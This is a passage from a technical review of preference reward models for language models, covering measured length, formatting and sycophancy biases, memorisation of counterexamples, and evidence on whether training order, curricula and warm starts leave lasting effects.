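It isn't surprising that scores from before training did harm, since an untrained head ranks about half of all pairs wrongly and the penalty therefore falls on many pairs more or less at random. But weights based on a single measurement of the model's sensitivity after the warm-up, when it had trained normally for the first 5% of the run, also did worse than no weights at all. The pairs on which a model relies on style early in training are apparently not a good guide to the pairs on which it will do so later.

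This fits the idea that reliance on shortcuts develops during training, but frequent updates could also help for another reason. Margins grow during training, and the effect of removing a heading is likely to grow with them. Measuring at every step would then shrink the weights of many confidently ranked pairs late in training, which could prevent overfitting whether or not style was the problem. Scores measured once can't have this effect. A control that reduced weights according to the margin alone would help separate the two explanations.

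Liu and colleagues didn't publish a curve of average sensitivity against the number of comparisons. With 32 pairs in each batch, the first hundred comparisons amount to three or four updates, all within the warm-up.

### The missing experiment

A search found no study that traces a language-model reward model through its first few hundred comparisons. The closest is by Christian and colleagues, whose first checkpoint came after 1,000 training steps and thousands of comparisons. Earlier checkpoints from an ordinary run wouldn't be enough to show which features are learned first, because the model may learn very little from its first hundred pairs.

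Wang and colleagues trained on 74,508 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,164 updates. The learning rate rose to its full value over the first 3% of these, about 35 updates. If it rose in equal steps, the first two updates, which cover 128 comparisons, used 1/35 and 2/35 of the full rate. In plain gradient descent, with gradients of equal size, they would together move the weights less than a tenth as far as one update at the full rate. The optimizers developers use in practice complicate this calculation, but the first hundred comparisons seem much less likely to have a lasting effect in a run like this than in one that starts at its highest learning rate, as InstructGPT's did.

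A suitable experiment would use small batches and a constant learning rate. Researchers could draw 50 random sets of 128 comparisons from one source, put each set in four different orders, and train a new reward model on each of the 200 sequences. After 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 128 comparisons, they would use each model to score the same test pairs. The two answers in each pair would differ in only one respect, such as length, formatting, politeness or a single fact.

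Raw margins from different stages of training would be hard to compare, because all the scores spread out as the model learns. Researchers could solve this by dividing each margin by the spread of scores among ordinary answers. They would also have to score the test pairs before training, since a head with random weights already favors some features.

If the models came to favor longer answers after training on nearly any of the 50 sets, the cause would be the source of the comparisons or the base model's representation. If some sets produced a preference for long answers and others for short ones, chance differences in sampling would be the better explanation. If all four runs on a set began with the same weights, any differences among them would be due to the order of the comparisons alone.

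Artificial labels could then separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the base model's representation. If coin tosses decide the labels, features predict the preferred answer only by chance, so the average preference for length across models should be close to zero. But if length is unusually easy to learn from the representation, individual models should still develop larger chance preferences for it than for correctness. Labels that depend only on correctness would show whether length gains weight simply because it correlates with correctness. Repeating the runs with a second base model would show how much of the result is specific to the first.

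The experiment would need only modest compute. Two hundred runs of 128 comparisons would use 25,600 comparisons, less than one and a half passes through WebGPT, although scoring the test pairs would add to this. Continuing some of the runs through the rest of the dataset would also show whether the early differences last.

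## What trained reward models still get wrong after many comparisons

Until someone runs that experiment, trained reward models are the best evidence on which shortcuts last. Most were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, so accidental patterns from the first hundred should have faded unless the training order preserved them. The shortcuts that remain probably come from the source of the comparisons, the base model or the training method.

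### Style against correctness

RM-Bench, the source of the Easy and Hard scores in the previous section, has about 1,330 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer in three styles, which *AdaJudge* (2026) lists as concise, detailed plain text and detailed markdown (text with headings, lists and bold type). Matching every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. *RM-Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, sorts them by whether style agrees with correctness:

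| | Incorrect answer concise | Incorrect answer detailed | Incorrect answer detailed, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed, with markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that responded only to correctness would do equally well on all three groups. One that responded only to style would get every Easy pair right, every Hard pair wrong, and do no better than chance on the Normal pairs. A Hard score below 50% means that style outweighs correctness more often than not. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the leading ones averaged 46.6% when style worked against correctness, so the 42.4% that Wang and colleagues measured for a Gemma 2 9B reward model is not unusual.

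Correcting a model for length mostly trades one kind of error for another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections consistently raised Hard scores and lowered Easy ones. This is what we would expect if a correction only removed a bonus for style. Suppose a model gets 90% of Easy pairs and 40% of Hard pairs right, and that each margin is the sum of a fixed bonus for correctness, a fixed bonus for style and normally distributed noise. The style bonus would then be about one and a half times the correctness bonus. Removing it would bring both scores to about 70%, so the average would rise only from 65% to 70%, and the model would be no better at recognizing a correct answer.

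A model can recognize most of the correct answers. The benchmark's online repository, THU-KEG's *RM-Bench*, lists a score of 80.2% on Hard pairs for DPSK-R1, presumably DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. A reasoning model can work through a problem before choosing, while an ordinary reward model only outputs a score.

### Changing one feature at a time

RM-Bench changes length and formatting together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features separately: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Both versions were rewritten so that side effects of rewriting would not favor either one. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four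 reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of comparisons.

The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed least about structure, at roughly 15%. Models and people both chose the structured version about 90% of the time, so the models' preference for structure isn't an error in itself. But two judges who ignored the question and each picked the list at random 90% of the time would disagree on only 18% of pairs, so the low disagreement is weak evidence that reward models can tell when a list is suitable.

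Some of these preferences were already in the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, an answer won 65.5% of the time when it was the only structured one and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training amplifies such small imbalances. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

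The opposite signs are good evidence of a mismatch but not of amplification, because even a slight bonus can produce a high correlation, as it can for length. The labels may also have been reasonable, since jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary answers, while the rewritten answers add jargon but no expertise.

The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which GPT-4o had added the unwanted feature to the rejected answer. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by 3.4 for length. It rose by 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not previously rewarded more than people did. Comparisons aimed at a finished model's bias can therefore reduce it quickly, but they can also overcorrect.

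### Length bias in newer models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of five reward models, also found overcorrection. It tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of Liu, Zeng and colleagues, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

A test of length bias used school math problems, whose solutions can be short or long without being less correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a wordy correct one (477). A model without a length bias would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one was wordy. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length, but it usually ranked the wordy correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models did worse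 when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have created the opposite preference.

A simple correlation between score and length would have hidden this. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still rise with length (rank correlation 0.27). Answers to different prompts differ in much besides length, so this figure can be positive even for a model that penalizes unnecessary words. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlations for the five models averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. The corresponding figures for Singhal and colleagues' 2023 models were between 0.55 and 0.72. The prompts and measures differ, but the gap is so large that dependence on length has probably shrunk a great deal.

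Other biases remain large. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also favored some positions in a list of answer options. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion | Average correlation with model style |
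|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% | 0.11 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.08 |

The ideal figures in the first two columns are 0% and 100%. The three Skywork models were trained with the same pipeline, so the differences among them probably reflect the size and pretraining of their base models. The last column shows how strongly the scores correlate with an answer's resemblance to the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured resemblance by how much more probable an answer is under one language model than under a panel of others. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of answers, but the correlations for some individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4.

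The researchers reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases by deleting a few directions from the hidden state, which lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. For length, they needed to delete only one direction, the average difference between the hidden states of wordy and concise answers. A linear model with a single weight on a single feature thus seems to describe the length bias fairly well, even in a trained network. It doesn't describe sycophancy, since reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other harm.

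Removing one bias from a reward model may also replace it with another. In the main experiment of *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty on length during reinforcement learning shortened a language model's answers as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish this outcome from a successful correction, so researchers have to examine what a language model writes after training against the corrected reward.

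### Memorizing the exceptions

Most preference datasets contain thousands of pairs in which the shorter answer won. A model that overrates length gets these pairs wrong, and training on them pushes strongly against the length weight, yet the preference for longer answers survives. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found one likely reason for this. A network can memorize these pairs and still favor longer answers elsewhere.

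They trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-1B 25 times on overlapping parts of the same dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from 5. For every pair, they compared the average probability that the models trained on it assigned to the person's choice with the average from the models that weren't. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the models could get the pair right from what they learned from other pairs. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, the models trained on the pair got it right only by memorizing it.

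The researchers used 57,900 pairs of answers from PRISM, written by 21 language models, and 137,000 from Community Alignment, all written by a single Llama model. They fitted a small network to predict how well the reward models would do on each pair, using 84 features of each answer and what they knew about the users.

The reward models did well on unseen pairs when the preferred answer was longer or more complex, and badly when it was simpler. They also did well when the preferred answer complied with the user's request, but had to memorize pairs in which the person preferred a refusal. These features mattered less for pairs in the training data. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs tended to have very brief preferred answers, sometimes a single word.

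Later comparisons may not correct an early mistake. The training loss on a counterexample falls whether the model weakens its general preference for length or learns only that one pair, so only new pairs can show which has happened.

In PRISM, the results depended most on which language models had written the two answers. The reward model wasn't given their names, but it could recognize their styles. It gave high scores to answers from the language models that people usually liked, and memorized the pairs in which a less popular one won. This is a sensible way to predict choices within PRISM, since popular models presumably do write better answers, but it is much less useful for judging a language model that wasn't in the dataset.

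The Community Alignment dataset has no such shortcut, but the reward models still did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of those users had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that explained the gap, and concluded that the models were memorizing a trait of how the dataset was assembled.

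They also found that the models memorized easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one answer. When the preference was stronger, the models predicted training pairs much better but unseen pairs hardly any better. Ideally, the models would use general rules for easy pairs and memorize only the difficult ones.

For PRISM, the loss may have contributed to this. It included a term from Meta's Llama 2 that requires the preferred response to lead by up to 1 extra point when the preference is stronger. Once the preferred response leads by 1 point, the pair's gradient is scaled by 0.27 if there is no extra requirement and by 0.5 if the requirement is the largest. The Community Alignment runs showed a similar pattern without this term, but there the researchers had to estimate the strength of each preference from prompts that several people had answered.

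The researchers trained all these models for three passes to bring out memorization. Accuracy on new pairs was highest after one pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A typical single-pass model has less opportunity to memorize. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but much larger models may behave differently.

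### When an error entered the model

An audit examines a model after training, so it can't show when the model acquired a bias. A preference for long answers might come from the first hundred comparisons or from data near the end. It may also have been present in the base model before any comparisons, like the value differences that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining. The newer models' aversion to wordy answers probably came from deliberate curation rather than early training.

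Comparing reward models before and after a known change in their training data narrows the possible explanations for their errors. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The developers had trained one on three datasets, including WebGPT, and the other on those three plus the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to the score.

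Eloquence added 1.40 points in the first model and 0.81 in the second, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09. The two models' scores covered about the same range, so the smaller bonus for eloquence wasn't just a change of scale. Adding a large dataset from a different source weakened the reward for style but left more than half of it in place.

The first model agreed with people on 57% of the HH-RLHF pairs, and the second agreed on 74%. Both models got the same 18% of pairs wrong, and the second model also missed 8% that the first had got right. Nearly a third of the second model's errors were therefore new. Some of these are probably on pairs with almost equal scores, whose order can flip by chance. Some of the shared errors may be due to wrong labels, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of those pairs.

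### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* shows more clearly how a bias changes, because Alibaba's Qwen team tested its models repeatedly during training. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass through about 15 million comparisons, drawn from votes on answers at the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

More data helped on only some kinds of test. The loss of all three models fell steadily, following a power law, on tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as RM-Bench's chat questions, where the wrong answer contains an inserted factual error. On questions with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the smallest improved on none of these tests. On subjective tests, with labels from website visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4, more data brought no improvement at any size.

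To measure reliance on style, the team correlated each model's preferences on new pairs of Stack Exchange answers with which answer was longer. The correlation started high and tended to fall as training continued, and larger models relied on length less. Formatting showed a similar but weaker pattern. The models' preferences always correlated more strongly with length than the voters' did.

Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed roughly level while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so from then on the model mostly learned to recognize good short answers.

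The reported preference for long answers falls without rising first, but the curve couldn't have shown a rise during the first hundred comparisons. Each batch held about 10,000 pairs, so a hundred comparisons were 1% of the first update. The learning rate also increased over roughly the first 1.5 million pairs. An untrained head has no systematic preference for long answers, so the preference probably rose from near zero before the first measurement.

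### Why reliance on length fell

WorldPM doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem of Moya and colleagues that more data from the same source generally leaves a spurious weight in place. The correlation between a model's choices and length can fall while its weight on length stays the same. Suppose a model always adds 0.4 for the longer answer, the bonus that fits a 60% preference, and its other features add a normally distributed amount unrelated to length. Early on, when that amount has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model picks the longer answer 79% of the time. After it has learned more and the standard deviation is 1.5, it does so 61% of the time. The correlation has dropped from 0.58 to 0.21, although the bonus for length hasn't changed. As with the models of Singhal and colleagues, a higher correlation than the voters' doesn't prove that the model overrates length.

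The weight on length may have fallen too, because the theorem's assumption of fixed features doesn't hold here. A large network may directly detect more of what the voters liked, and training can improve its features further, so length adds less to its predictions. This would explain why the larger models relied on length less after seeing the same data. About 12.6 million pairs into training, the 72-billion-parameter model's loss dropped suddenly. The Qwen team thinks the model had learned a better representation, though an unusual stretch of data could also have caused the drop. More data also meant more updates, so some of the decline in the weight on length could be the slow fading of an early overshoot, which the linearized equations predict for correlated features.

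The source of the comparisons never changed, so it can't explain the decline in reliance on length, but it probably affects how far the decline can go. Answer length and votes are only weakly correlated on Stack Exchange, so the labels contain little preference for length. If the judges strongly favored long answers, a model could become just as good at spotting errors and still give longer answers a large bonus. WorldPM's results don't rule out a permanent bonus, since reliance on length never fell even to the voters' level.

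A difference in taste between forum voters and other judges may also explain part of the flat subjective results. The Qwen team checked this by predicting the test labels from both the model's score and the answers' style. Adding style made little difference for labels from trained annotators, but a large difference for labels from GPT-4 and from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. That large difference grew during training, apparently because the models were losing a preference for style that those judges still had. However, more data didn't improve the predictions even when they included style.

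### How much of the preference for length is legitimate

The Qwen team points out that a longer forum answer usually took more effort to write and may well be better. If so, a reward model that can't check the content is right to give length some credit. The newer models' poor results with wordy correct answers show that a model can also give length too little credit.

Fein and colleagues accept this argument. They allow scores to be related to length, as long as extra words don't lead a model to choose an incorrect answer over a correct one. They cite research that separates an answer's desirability from its information density, since two answers of equal length can contain very different amounts of information. Their standard is easy to apply to math problems but difficult for advice or essays, where people disagree about which details are useful.

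How much credit a reward model should give for length also depends on how the answers will be judged. When the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model picked the best of 256 answers, its results on the benchmark AlpacaEval peaked at 0.6 million training pairs, while its results on Arena Hard kept improving until about 10 million. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but only Arena Hard's instructions ask for concise answers. AlpacaEval scores rise strongly with length unless they are corrected for it. A reward model that was losing its preference for length would therefore look worse on AlpacaEval and better on Arena Hard.

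A preference for longer answers can be justified for one kind of answer and wrong for another. The Qwen team found an extreme case in a programming test that paired correct and incorrect programs from four language models. For Gemma 2 9B, length was almost unrelated to correctness, with a correlation of +0.05. For Claude 3 Haiku the correlation was −0.62, which means that the shorter program was the correct one in about 81% of pairs. Choosing the longer answer, a rule that works on forum answers, would usually pick the wrong program in the Claude 3 Haiku pairs.

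## Experiments on training order and starting point

Comparing models trained on the same data in different orders can reveal path dependence, which auditing one finished model can't. Suppose that in 100 of 50,000 pairs, length happens to look far more important than in the rest. One model sees those 100 pairs first, and another sees them scattered through the run. If both end up giving length the same weight, seeing those pairs first had no lasting effect on that weight.

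Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a language-model reward model. The closest experiments sort preference data from easy to hard or collect it in rounds. Most of the other evidence comes from image classifiers, simulated robots and text classifiers, and applies to reward models only by analogy.

### How a linear model forgets

The linearized equations used earlier show how fast a simple model recovers from a bad start. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, each training step multiplies the distance between its weight and its resting point by

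1 − ηλ/4,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the feature's average squared difference. In the 100-pair example, length differs in every pair, so λ is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, half of any early error is gone after 27 steps, and about three millionths of it remain after 500. A feature that differs in only one pair in a hundred has a λ of 0.01, and 88% of an early error in its weight survives the same 500 steps.

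A linear model therefore corrects an early mistake about length quickly, because almost every later pair contains evidence about length. Mistakes about rare features last much longer. (The weight returns to its resting point, not to zero, so any data bias stays.)

With enough training, the slow errors disappear too, because the loss of a linear head is convex (shaped like a bowl) and a mild penalty on large weights gives it a single lowest point.

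Training that stops sooner leaves a trace of the order. For one step on batch A and one on batch B, the weights after A-then-B minus the weights after B-then-A are approximately

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where g is a batch's gradient and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. *Commutator Memory* (2026) studies this leftover in language models and confirms that swapping two updates reverses its sign. In the linear example, suppose A favors long answers with a mean difference of 0.20 and B favors short ones equally strongly. The weight on length ends at −0.00025 if A comes first and +0.00025 if A comes last. The later batch wins, but only by a fortieth of one step.

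A decaying learning rate partly offsets forgetting by making early steps larger. If the rate falls linearly to zero over 500 steps, the first step has almost twice as much influence on the rare feature's final weight as a step halfway through. For length, forgetting is so fast that the halfway step still has about 50 times as much influence as the first. Large margins also slow forgetting. The 4 in the formula comes from the slope of the logistic curve at a margin of zero, and the slope at a margin of 4 is 14 times smaller.

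In a deep network, the loss can have many valleys, and the early data can affect which features the network builds, so two runs may stay different however long they continue. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that early training can be especially important even when every layer is linear, so depth alone may be enough to make it so.

### Bad starts in image classifiers and robots

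Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, first trained an image classifier only on blurred images, then for 160 more passes on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up with one trained normally, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. The harm was greater in deeper networks. It also occurred with a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay can't be the whole explanation.

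When training began with upside-down images or scrambled labels instead, the network recovered soon after the data returned to normal. Blur removes the fine detail that the lower layers need to learn from, whereas the damage from scrambled labels can be fixed largely in the last layer. A hundred misleading comparisons seem more like scrambled labels, since the reward model's base model already learned to represent text in pretraining. If the analogy holds, the reward model should recover.

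However, a network can get a bad start even from good data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) randomly split image datasets in half. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving and then on the full dataset, and trained another on the full dataset from the beginning. Both had access to the same images by the end.

| Model and dataset (Adam optimizer) | Accuracy from a fresh start | Accuracy from a warm start |
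|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| 18-layer network, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Logistic regression, which is convex, was barely affected. For the deep networks, the gap was larger when the first round contained a smaller share of the data, and a few passes through the first half were enough to cause it. Both results are cause for concern when a reward model starts with a hundred pairs and keeps training on them.

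New images produced much larger gradients than old ones, and the network still ended up worse, so weak corrections from the later images don't explain the gap. Ash and Adams closed it by shrinking all the weights between rounds, for example to 60% of their size, and adding a little noise, which made the gradients from old and new images more equal. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) also found that continued training can match retraining from scratch with less computation if the model keeps full access to the old data. The damage from a warm start therefore depends at least partly on the training method.

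In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and the researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on them before normal training began. The robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps. This shows the risk of training repeatedly on a tiny dataset, but it is little evidence about training on that dataset once. A reward model trained in one pass with 64 pairs per batch gets only about two updates from its first hundred comparisons.

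In a second experiment, the researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which made it fail, and gave its recorded experience to a new agent with fresh networks. The new agent learned quickly, so the data had been good enough and the fault lay in the old agent's weights. Periodically resetting some or all of the layers while keeping the recorded experience improved results on Atari games and robot control.

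### Text classifiers that settle on different rules

All those networks learned from scratch, while a reward model starts from a language model. Ash and Adams point out that starting from another task's weights often helps when data for the new task is scarce, as it is for a reward model with a hundred comparisons. But pretraining doesn't guarantee that all runs reach the same solution.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, all trained from BERT, an early pretrained language model. The runs differed only in a random seed, which set the initial weights of the new last layer and the order of the data. Many of the models did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but they differed on special test sentences. Some relied on shared words and would accept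 "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat", while others were sensitive to sentence structure.

The researchers then mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. The loss stayed low when both models used the same kind of rule and rose when they used different kinds, so the two groups were in separate regions of low loss. In a related task, detecting duplicate questions, models near the border between the groups sometimes crossed it as training continued, but those deep inside a group became more firmly settled there. Chance events early in fine-tuning could therefore determine which rule a pretrained model ends up using.

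This is the best evidence that something like a lasting preference for length could arise by chance in a reward model. It doesn't show that the first examples were responsible, because the initial weights varied along with the order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied the two separately, also with BERT, and found that they contributed about equally to differences in accuracy. The differences were largest on small datasets. But the paper varied the order over the whole run, so the last hundred examples could have caused a difference as easily as the first hundred.

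### Hidden history in newer language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find traces of training history in larger models, but they mostly suggest that recent data is important. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model. Each copy was trained on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, equal to about 1% of the model's earlier training data, and then received identical instruction training. At that point, the copy trained on safety text and the copy trained on web text refused harmful requests about equally often. After both received the same DPO training, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy.

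Models that behaved the same had therefore differed in a way that affected later learning. If the same is true of reward models, two that agree on every test pair could respond differently to the next batch of comparisons. But in a control with the same two texts in opposite orders, the safety text gave protection only when it came last. The effect also nearly disappeared when the researchers added the 500 million tokens to a model already trained on about 4 trillion. The first hundred comparisons of a long run come early and are a tiny share of the total, so these results give little reason to expect them to have a lasting effect.

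A model can also retain information about order without acting on it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned language models on several datasets in turn and found that a simple linear classifier could identify from the hidden states which data had come earlier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier distinguished the first dataset from the sixth about 85% of the time. When the datasets were mixed from the start, it did no better than guessing.

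Another worry is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how fast they could learn Vietnamese. A model with 83 million parameters began to get worse at this only after seven rotations, or 280 billion tokens, and larger models began to decline later. A hundred comparisons are too few to have this effect. The base model could still make a reward model harder to train, since *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less successful.

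Other effects of order may also be smaller in larger models. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), the order of the pretraining text affected training stability in small models, and the differences narrowed in larger ones. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found that supervised fine-tuning quickly gave Qwen models many specialized features that then stabilized early. Reward modeling is also supervised, so its features might settle early too. But that study trained models to solve problems rather than to score answers, and "early" could still mean long after the first hundred examples.

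### From easy pairs to hard ones

The most direct evidence that order matters for reward models comes from curriculum learning, in which developers sort the training data by difficulty. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) made preference pairs at several levels of difficulty. For an easy pair, they instructed a language model to write one good answer and one bad one. For a medium pair, they combined one of these deliberately good or bad answers with an ordinary answer. A hard pair contained two ordinary answers, and another language model chose between them.

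Reward models were trained on the same total number and kinds of pairs in three orders, and a language model was then trained against each reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to those of the original language model.

| Base model and task | Easy to hard | Stages in random order | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 92% | 85% | 82% |
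| Gemma 2B, helpfulness | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Gemma 2B, summarization | 88% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmlessness | 93% | 86% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, helpfulness | 95% | 87% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B, summarization | 92% | 85% | 81% |

Reversing the order lowered results by 10 to 13 points. In the paper's main comparisons, the standard deviation over five runs was at most 4 points, so a drop this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

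But the experiment changed both the beginning and the end of training. The successful order finished with pairs of ordinary answers, which are probably the most similar to what the reward model must score later, while the reversed order finished with artificial contrasts. For Gemma, a reward model trained on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary, scored 83%, 86% and 80% on the three tasks, better than the reversed curriculum on each. Finishing on easy pairs may have partly overwritten what the model had learned from the hard ones. That would be a recency effect rather than a lasting effect of the first comparisons.

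Comparing two orders that differ only before a shared final stage would help settle the question. An ordinary run with all the pairs fully mixed would be another useful control, because the random order in the table shuffled whole stages and so still presented the data in large blocks. Each block was a quarter of the dataset, far more than a hundred pairs.

Experiments on DPO tend to show better results when easy pairs come first. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, called a pair easy if its two answers had very different ratings. They found that easy-to-hard order beat random order on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. They also trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs at each of three difficulty levels, and the easy pairs produced faster learning and better results than the hard ones. This second test isn't evidence about order, because it compared training on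 different pairs.

Some curricula change more than the order of the comparisons. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier method, Curri-DPO, that ranks four answers to each prompt and pairs the best with the worst, then with the third, then with the second. At each stage, it also replaces the reference model against which DPO measures change, so any improvement over ordinary DPO could come from that replacement rather than from the order.

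### What an easy pair teaches

A pair is easy when its answers differ in an obvious way. That difference may be what the judge cares about, or it may only be correlated with it. If the preferred answer in every easy pair is both correct and longer, for example, the labels don't distinguish correctness from length, so the weight the reward model gives each feature depends on how its network represents them.

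If the network represents length with numbers twice as large as those for correctness, length contributes four times as much to the margin. When the margin on the easy pairs reaches 4, length supplies 3.2 of it and correctness 0.8. If the model then compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one, the correct answer's margin is −2.4, and the model gives it an 8% chance of winning. If the numbers for correctness had been the larger ones, the model would have learned from the same easy pairs to rely mostly on correctness.

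Hard pairs can repair this only if they include some in which the short correct answer wins, because such a pair now pushes the weights with strength 0.92. The network must also change its general rule instead of memorizing these pairs as exceptions, which Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models sometimes do.

*Curriculum-RLAIF* builds its easy pairs with the method behind RLCD, the dataset in which Singhal and colleagues found the strongest link between length and label. A reward model trained on these pairs first probably learns a strong preference for longer answers. The high win rates in *Curriculum-RLAIF* don't show that the hard pairs corrected this preference, since the GPT-4o judge may also rate long answers higher. Pang and colleagues report a tendency toward overly long answers in their own experiments. They reduced it by training the language model to imitate the preferred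 answer in the hardest pairs, instead of applying the DPO loss to them.

Using a reward model to sort the pairs can bring its biases into the curriculum. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), on image generation, treats pairs with a wide score gap as easy, on the theory that such images differ in coarse, visible ways. It discards pairs with very small gaps, partly to avoid learning the reward model's biases. But a bias can also widen a gap. If a reward model overrates length, pairs with a large difference in length will count as easy and come first. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues against relying on a single measure of how distinguishable two outputs are, and combines several measures of difficulty.

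### Continuing with the old reward model or starting again

A search found no study of language-model reward models that compares a warm start with retraining from the original language model on the same comparisons. Ash and Adams's results suggest that retraining from the original model would be safer, but their fresh networks had random weights, and resetting a language model to random weights also erases its pretraining. When *FIRE* (2026) fully reset a small GPT model that was losing plasticity, the reset model did no better than the one that had continued training.

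Developers who describe their pipelines often train each new reward model afresh from pretrained weights. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for example, researchers added each round of human feedback to the earlier data and trained the new reward model from the original pretrained agent's weights.

The closest experiment is by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, a large gold reward model labelled them, and the team trained a small reward model and then a new language model. Every reward model started from the same base with a new random head, so the only possible link to earlier rounds was the data. The team compared three ways of choosing that data:

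- Training on the comparisons from all the rounds gave the best language models.
- A fixed-size sample from all the rounds was slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.
- Using only the latest comparisons still gave a large improvement over stopping after one round.

Keeping the oldest comparisons evidently did no net harm, but the combined dataset was up to four times as large, which could explain its whole advantage. Under this design, a misleading first hundred comparisons would stay in the data, but their share would fall from 10% in round one to 2.5% in round four.

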